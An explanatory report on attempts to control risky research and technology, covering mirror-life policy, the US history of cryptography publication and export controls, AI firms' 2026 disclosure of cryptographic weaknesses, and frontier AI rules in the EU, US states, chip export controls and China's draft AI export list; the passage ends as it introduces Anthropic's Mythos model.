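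The group would still allow research on individual mirror molecules. These have medical uses because the body breaks them down more slowly and they provoke a weaker immune response (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the risks and how close research should be allowed to come to creating a living mirror cell.

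The 2025 executive order didn't mention mirror organisms, but the 2026 policy does, in a footnote that counts creating one as making a biological agent more harmful. That description fits awkwardly because there is no existing agent to make more harmful, but it means the government won't fund the work. The warning probably influenced the footnote, which appeared 19 months later. Some scientists think a ban is premature. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against making mirror life, according to 虎嗅网, so an American company using its own money could still legally try.

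## Cryptography, where control of research and export was tried and abandoned

The US government also had little power over cryptographers who didn't need its money. From the mid-1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, tried to limit what cryptographers published through research grants, patent law and finally persuasion. Export controls on encryption products lasted longer, but the government had given up most of them by 2000.

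### How strangers can share a secret

Until the 1970s, few people outside governments used strong codes. The sender and receiver needed the same secret key, so they had to share it beforehand by some safe route, such as a courier. This was practical for an army but not for a shop with many customers.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens to everything they send. With very small numbers, it works like this:

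- Alice and Bob openly agree on two numbers, 23 and 5.
- Alice picks a secret number, 6. She raises 5 to the power of 6, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8.
- Bob does the same with his own secret number, 15, and sends Alice the remainder, 19.
- Alice raises 19 to the power of 6, Bob raises 8 to the power of 15, and both divide by 23. They get the same remainder, 2, which is their key.

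The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but she needs one of the secret numbers to work out the key. With numbers this small, she could easily find it by trial and error. In 1976, nobody knew a practical way to find it when the numbers were hundreds of digits long.

The following year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised another public-key system, RSA. They offered to post a technical report to anyone who asked, and 7,000 people did, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). The NSA regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, although it accepted that they had invented it without seeing secret material. British government cryptographers had discovered public-key methods a few years earlier and kept them secret until 1997, but their secrecy didn't stop outsiders from finding the same ideas.

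The NSA had missed a chance to interfere with RSA. It reviewed Rivest's application for a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), but the wording was so general that the reviewers didn't see where the work might lead. In 1977 the NSF agreed to keep sending the NSA proposals on cryptography for comment, but reserved the right to fund them anyway, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982). In 1980 the NSA warned that publishing the results of new projects by Rivest and Adleman could harm national security, and offered to discuss funding the two men itself. Adleman feared that the agency would classify his work. The NSF ended up funding both.

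### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium with more of them. He warned that publishing such papers might break the arms-export rules, which covered technical information about codes as well as code machines. On this view, publishing a paper could count as exporting a weapon because foreigners read scientific journals.

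Meyer gave only his home address in the letter, but reporters discovered that he worked for the NSA. Accounts differ on whether the agency was behind it. Vermeer describes it as a notice from the NSA, while the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) calls it unofficial. A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. He wrote the letter on Admiral Bobby Ray Inman's first day as NSA director.

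Stanford's lawyer concluded that Hellman and his students could legally publish, but he couldn't rule out prosecution. He advised the students not to present their own papers, because the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. Hellman gave the talks at the symposium in October while his students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig stood on stage beside him, and the government took no action.

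In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing their ideas on cryptography. The lawyers thought a carefully written system of review before publication might be lawful. Bobby Inman, the director of the National Security Agency at the time, disagreed with their reading of the existing rules.

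Patent law gave the NSA a stronger power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep it secret. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist, had invented partly with federal funding from the NSF. About six months later Davida received a secrecy order, which gave no reasons and no end date. He risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents.

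Carl Nicolai and two other engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, includes a reader's extracts from the NSA's internal history, which show that the agency's own experts disagreed about the order. Two directorates opposed it. One official pointed out that the scrambler used well-known techniques and that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate wanted the scrambler kept secret, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security".

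Both secrecy orders caused a public outcry. The government withdrew Davida's in June 1978 and Nicolai's that October. Inman then required a board of senior NSA staff to agree before the agency asked for another. The Act remained in force, and 5,915 secrecy orders on inventions of all kinds were in effect at the end of the 2020 fiscal year.

### Voluntary review before publication

Inman also had a bill drafted, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, to restrict cryptographic research. The NSA's history describes it as "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom. The Atomic Energy Act had not met that resistance in 1946, when the bomb had just shown what physics research could do, whereas nobody could point to a comparable disaster caused by cryptographic research.

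So Inman turned to persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, with the NSA's top lawyer as a member. The group considered requiring authors to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA but rejected the idea, partly because its members had no security clearance and couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. They recommended a voluntary system instead. Authors would send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the agency would reply promptly with any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or accept the result.

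Davida, also a member of the group, cast the only vote against the plan. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge of how to build a working system, and he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It raised concerns about two and settled both cases with the authors. Wallerstein thinks the review system suited cryptography because the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. It was also easy for them to cooperate because so few papers raised concerns. But the NSA worried that an author might publish a "blockbuster" without showing it to the agency first.

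The review lasted about a decade before it "fell apart", as Inman put it, because people had found so many uses for cryptography. Gregory Breit's wartime committee on fission also relied on cooperation, but it worked through the journals, so authors could not easily avoid it.

### The 40-bit limit

The arms-export rules still applied to encryption products, which the State Department licensed, with advice from the NSA, under the same list as tanks and missiles. In 1992 it agreed with software companies to quickly approve mass-market programs that used certain ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. Companies could get licences for stronger products mainly when selling to special customers such as banks.

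A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Someone who knows the cipher can try them one at a time until the message makes sense. The table shows how long it takes to try every key at two speeds. On average, a search succeeds in half that time.

| Key length | Possible keys | At 1 million keys a second | At 90 billion keys a second |
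|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 13 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,300 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ years | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

Damien Doligez, a French researcher, reached roughly the slower speed in August 1995, when he used about 120 workstations and two larger computers to break a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, reached the faster speed in 1998 with a machine that cost less than $250,000. It found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, with some luck.

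Lengthening a key from 40 bits to 56 multiplies the work of trying every key by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A 40-bit limit therefore left a product open to attack by any government or determined student. Going from 56 bits to 128 multiplies the work by another 2⁷², so even a much faster key-search machine would need far longer than the age of the universe, about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years.

The 56-bit key came from the Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data and which banks also used. The NSA had tried to persuade IBM, which designed the standard, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. In 1979, Inman publicly denied that the agency had tampered with the standard to weaken it. Stanford Magazine calls his denial misleading, if not incorrect.

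Longer keys cost software companies almost nothing. The export version of Netscape's browser even created a 128-bit key and then sent 88 bits of it unencrypted, so only 40 stayed secret.

### The Clipper chip and the Zimmermann investigation

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would split a copy of each chip's own key between two agencies, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves. Companies didn't have to use the chip, but the government planned to buy it for its own telephones and to allow its export.

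Privacy groups objected to the Clipper chip because officials would hold a copy of every user's key. Criminals could use other products, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that American officials could listen to. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a technical flaw. The chip attached a block of data to each call so that police could identify the right key. The receiving chip tested the block with a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the data, so a false block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. By trying blocks at random, a user could find one that passed in under an hour and keep the strong encryption without the police access. Few people bought Clipper telephones.

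Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had already shown how little the export rules could do to stop the spread of free software. In 1991 he gave away PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. A friend posted it on American computer networks, and people abroad soon had copies. Federal prosecutors investigated for about three years whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

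By then MIT Press had printed the program's entire source code as a book, which didn't need an export licence. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of a later version and rebuilt the program legally. The State Department had already distinguished between printed and electronic code in 1994, when it ruled that Schneier's textbook on cryptography could leave the country freely but that a floppy disk containing the book's programs could not.

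### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. The government argued that a program is more like a device than a book because it makes a computer do something.

In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It held that the First Amendment protects cryptographers' source code because they use it to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also held that the licensing rules, which required people to get official permission before speaking, were an unlawful prior restraint. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse, set no firm deadline for a decision, and didn't let applicants challenge a refusal in court. The judges limited their ruling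 to source code and did not hold that all software is speech.

In September 1999 the court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the new hearing, and the case ended without another appeals ruling. The withdrawn opinion is therefore not binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter containing code but would need a licence to export the electronic version. A trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that source code is mainly functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed the ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that the government may still regulate code because of what it does, if the government has a strong enough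 interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to the trial court without striking down any rule.

Both opinions treat source code as a form of speech, but neither rules out government control of software, especially the compiled programs that companies sell.

### Relaxing the rules

The government relaxed the export rules in three main steps:

| Date | Change |
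|---|---|
| December 1996 | Commercial encryption moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for police to recover keys |
| December 1998 | Companies could export 56-bit products without that promise, and stronger products to banks, insurers and some other businesses |
| January 2000 | After one technical review, companies could sell products with keys of any length to private buyers in most countries. Anyone could post source code online after notifying the government |

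The rules never stopped Americans from using encryption programs with keys of any length at home, but a company needed a licence to sell the same programs in France. The United States came closest to domestic controls in 1997, when the FBI asked for a law requiring encryption products to give police access. A House committee approved such a measure, but Congress didn't pass it. France, by contrast, required official permission to use strong encryption until the late 1990s.

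Many Americans still ended up with weak encryption. Companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product, and some sold the weak one everywhere.

### Why the controls collapsed

The most obvious explanation for why the controls on cryptography were abandoned is the lack of a physical chokepoint. An enrichment plant needs uranium and specialised machines, but anyone with a computer can copy an encryption program or write one from a published description. The controls therefore couldn't stop determined users, but this doesn't explain why they lasted until 2000, even though people abroad had been copying PGP since 1991.

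The controls lasted partly because a few large American companies supplied most of the world's browsers and operating systems, and those companies obeyed the law. For a time, this let the government restrict encryption through them. Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, though the users who most worried the NSA could still get it. Demand may also have been low for reasons unrelated to the controls. Inman recalled that people outside governments adopted cryptography much more slowly than he had expected, even when good products were available.

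Foreign supply weakened the case for the controls. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Each licence the US government refused could mean a sale for one of those suppliers. The government tried to get other exporting countries to adopt the same rules, as it had with nuclear equipment. In December 1998, 33 countries agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but their companies also wanted the sales, and they exempted free software and dropped the limit two years later.

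Commercial demand for encryption changed most during the 1990s, and the timing of that change best fits the collapse of the controls. In the 1970s, Inman thought drug dealers were almost the only private buyers of encryption. Once people began shopping and banking on the internet, weak encryption threatened ordinary customers, and software companies had a lot of money at stake. The National Academies concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. By 1999, more than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to relax the controls, though it never became law.

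The courts probably had a smaller effect. The administration announced the last major relaxation in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory, so the ruling may have hurried it. But the first relaxation came before any appeals court had ruled, and the *Junger* decision came after the last relaxation. Neither case protected the finished products that companies most wanted to export. The courts' influence is clearest in the January 2000 rules, which gave published source code special treatment.

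The controls also harmed public security. Programmers had built support for weak "export-grade" encryption into common standards, and it stayed there after the law changed. Vermeer notes that it was still causing vulnerabilities in 2015, and that researchers linked the practice to flaws found in 2023 in a radio standard used by emergency services.

### The discoveries of December 2026

In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published two attacks they found using its model Claude. One weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected systems in use.

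On 2 December the NSA warned that AI companies had told it about weaknesses in "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA didn't describe the weaknesses, so it was unclear whether the warning was about a theoretical attack on some of these newer methods that Anthropic had published two days earlier.

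The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published work, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels and wouldn't name the algorithms. He saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

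On 5 December Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic 2026), the companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay 2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

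These are roughly the "blockbuster" results the NSA feared in 1982, and the people who found them went to the government first. The statement describes consultation and mentions no order to keep the findings secret, although the government had restricted foreign nationals' access to AI models that June.

The companies had better reasons to stay quiet than Hellman did. He wanted to publish a way to protect messages, which would help users as soon as they adopted it, whereas publishing a way to break a cipher exposes its users until they switch to another. Security researchers often give defenders time to fix a flaw before revealing it, and these two companies rely on the affected cryptography themselves.

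Their silence will help only until somebody else finds the same weaknesses. Two companies have already done so independently, and the statement notes that laboratories outside America are also doing research. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Britain has kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, though about 70% of the country's internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

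## Laws that reach AI developers in Europe, the American states and the chip trade

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have consulted the US government by choice, but the EU's AI Act and a California law require companies that build frontier models to assess dangerous models and report on them. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The United States also restricts who can get the chips used to train these models, and China has proposed controls on exporting the models.

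### How the EU came to regulate models

The European Commission's April 2021 draft sorted AI systems by how people would use them. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. A longer list of "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring and border control, stayed legal, but makers would have to test and document these systems before selling them. Chatbots had to tell people they were machines. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most regulators elsewhere were issuing ethics guidelines at the time.

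The draft therefore imposed duties before release, but only the intended use could trigger them. It had no provisions for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. If a company built one and a customer turned it into a hiring tool, the customer would have been responsible for the tool without being able to see how the model was trained.

National governments noticed this gap before the public did. Their joint position, adopted on 6 December 2022, extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems and left the details for later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, too late to have inspired the idea. But ChatGPT made the gap much harder to ignore, because a single product could write essays, computer code and legal advice, and regulators could not classify it using a list of uses.

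The European Parliament went further in June 2023. It wanted the makers of large models to identify and reduce risks, test the models and register them, regardless of how customers later used them.

France, Germany and Italy nearly stopped this. In a joint paper that November, they argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology, and proposed codes of conduct with no penalties at first. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two young companies that the French and German governments hoped would compete with the Americans, had lobbied against binding rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and European rules, reports that national governments had been reluctant from the start to regulate model makers.

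The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy on copyright. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack. The compromise gave the Parliament binding duties backed by fines, and gave the three governments light treatment for most models and a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply.

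The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so a company that never offers its model in Europe has no duties under it. The one duty that can arise during training is to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The EU uses a compute threshold to identify AI models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, such as single additions or multiplications. The maker can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers just as risky.

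Researchers estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

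Meta's Llama 3.1, published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Llama's training compute is nearly four times the European threshold but only 38% of the 10²⁶ operations that the American state laws mostly use. It therefore counts as a systemic risk in the EU but falls outside the rules in California.

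The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek then used V3 as the base for R1, the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025.

CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true numbers are probably higher, because many developers don't publish enough to support an estimate.

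A compute threshold is convenient because a developer can calculate how much compute a model will use before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But compute is only a rough guide to the danger, as is the method used to make a crop, which Europe's rules on genetic modification rely on.

A paper on the website of the research institute LawAI calls this problem "governance misspecification", which happens when a law relies on something easy to measure and the measure stops serving the law's purpose. Some mismatch is worth accepting. A speed limit of 55 is easier to enforce than an order to drive safely, even though people can drive dangerously at 50. But a poor measure can create a loophole. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union then developed missiles that would come down before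 completing an orbit.

For AI, the most likely loophole comes from technical progress. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can do what only a model above it could do before. Some models also give better answers by computing for longer on each question, which a threshold for training doesn't count. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, which should help if it acts quickly enough.

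### Model rules in force, high-risk rules postponed

Most of the duties in the original draft have still not taken effect. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules on high-risk uses but did not change the timetable for model makers.

| Rules | Original start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | February 2025 | In force |
| Duties of model makers | August 2025 | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
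| Labels on AI content | August 2026 | In force, after extra time until 2 December for marking by existing systems |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU still intends to regulate uses. The reasons given in the regulation for the delay are late technical standards and countries' failure to set up their authorities in time. The high-risk rules cover many industries in 27 countries, whereas the model rules need one enforcer and apply mainly to a handful of companies.

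The same regulation added a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers selling and using such systems. Lawmakers could name the harmful use in this case, and they explicitly allowed companies to keep developing the technical ability to generate images.

The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, access models to evaluate them and order changes. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

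The office is small for this job, with 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Most of the leading American developers have signed the code of practice, but Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign at all. Meta must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

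Under the code, companies should have outside experts evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find suitable experts. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for harm to someone's health or property.

### The American reporting order and the veto of SB 1047

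The figure of 10²⁶ comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies had to tell the government when they were training a model above that threshold and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order placed no limits on developers. President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, but by then state legislators had borrowed its threshold.

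California's SB 1047 would have gone much further than either the order or the EU. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, as well as some expensive modified versions. Before training, the developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. It would also have required outside audits and made companies that rent out large computing clusters check who their customers were.

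Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, whether or not a model was used in a risky setting. And he feared that it would hold back innovation in a state where many leading AI companies are based.

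These objections would lead to different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a law should cover more models, but if the danger depends on the setting, it should regulate uses. Newsom said that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The companies' opposition probably influenced him as well. CSIS describes the industry's resistance as significant, and its interviews with experts suggest that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

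### What the state laws require

Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* after the veto, and in September 2025 he signed a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
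| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Outside audit | Required | Optional | Optional | Required every year from 2028 |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | No | No | No |

The main duties in California and New York apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

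SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, but doesn't limit which models it may train. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon until it has added safeguards. If it released the model without them, California could fine it up to $1 million. But the developer chose that limit and can change it by publishing the new version with its reasons.

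American drug law had a similar gap between 1906 and 1938, when a company could sell almost anything with an honest label. SB 1047 would have moved closer to the 1938 Act by having the state set its own standard for releasing a model, although no official would have had to approve the model first. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, also banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text dropped the ban and the compulsory audits.

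CSIS concludes that the laws that passed mirror what the industry already does, while the most demanding bills failed. This makes the laws look weak, and a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework. But industry practice is uneven. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute index cited by CSIS, only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. A legal duty could make the others catch up, and it makes quietly dropping promises harder for a company when a competitor gets ahead. The laws may not last in their current form, since the Trump administration wants a federal law that overrides them.

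### Chips as a chokepoint

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. These rules control an input to AI development, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. Unlike encryption programs, chips are physical objects that officials can count.

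The control limits who can train a large model and has no effect on what American companies may train. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its purpose as keeping Chinese companies from getting the computing power to develop frontier models for military and civilian use. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

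The 2022 rule covered only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with one another, so Nvidia soon made versions with slower connections for Chinese customers. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 of them. In October 2023 the government dropped the connection-speed test. It also extended the controls on chipmaking machines to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

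The rules have not only become stricter:

- In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that it also controlled exports of some closed models' weights, the trained parameters that anyone would need to run a copy.
- In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule, after protests from companies and allied governments.
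- In January 2026 officials stopped presuming that they would refuse licences to sell China certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, and began deciding case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and checks on who will use the chips remotely.
- In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's operations anywhere in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates this requirement to 2023.

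The limits on shipping chips still let a Chinese company rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and download the trained model. Uranium controls never had this gap, because a country that enriches uranium in somebody else's plant still has to get the product shipped home. BIS (2026) stated that a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 should stop companies from using remote access to get around the chip limits.

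The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

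At 40% of their top speed, which is typical for training, 760 of these chips would need just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. Training Llama 3.1 would take them four years, whereas Meta used up to 16,000 H100s and finished in months. So the rule allows Chinese companies to rent enough computing power for research and smaller models, but not enough to compete at the frontier.

Data centres that already provide more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group that works as one, so a customer might stay under it by renting from several unconnected ones, though training one model that way would be slow and awkward. The rule also depends on what exporters know about their customers, and Iraq defeated that kind of control in the 1980s with brokers and false certificates. The US government was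 worried enough about diversion to require licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned operations.

The same rule formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its general licensing requirement for model weights, but the United States kept its controls on chips.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

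China took the opposite approach a month earlier and proposed controls on the product. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and require permission to export the other 26. The banned AI technologies include the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

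Under the list of restricted technologies, an exporter needs permission for a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the ten best in the world (荣智慧, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*). The first threshold is the same as in Biden's order. The ranking test would catch small models that perform unusually well, which were one of Newsom's concerns about SB 1047, but a company can't know before training whether its model will rank that high.

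AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft's controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, or sells or licenses the technology to a foreign company. The draft doesn't limit what Chinese companies may train or sell at home, and foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces.

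Technology that is already public is exempt. The exemption would cover many of the best Chinese models, which have open weights, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to run or alter. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the limit but ranks in the top ten. It would be exempt because DeepSeek has published it. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so Baidu would need permission to deploy it abroad. The American encryption rules of 2000 also treated published source code more leniently than finished products.

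The official reason for the controls is the risk of "misuse and abuse", according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). Fear of losing technology to the United States better explains the exemptions, since making a dangerous model free to download doesn't make it safer. 荣智慧 links the draft to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. China's economic planning agency blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it had called off the deal. Until the ministries adopt a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

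## The United States government and frontier AI models in 2026

In June 2026, four months before China's draft controls on AI model exports, the US government used its own export law against two American models. This was a sharp change of course for the Trump administration, which had been removing rules on AI since January 2025, beginning with President Biden's reporting order. In December 2025, it issued an executive order telling the Commerce Department to list state AI laws that were too burdensome, and the White House considered using federal funds to press states to stop enforcing them, as 高 (2026) recounts in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*.

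### Anthropic's warning about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was very good at finding flaws in software. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the company warned hackers could turn this ability against critical computer networks. The ability is dual-use, because a bank's engineers could use such a model to find and repair a hole in their system, and a thief could use it to find the same hole first.

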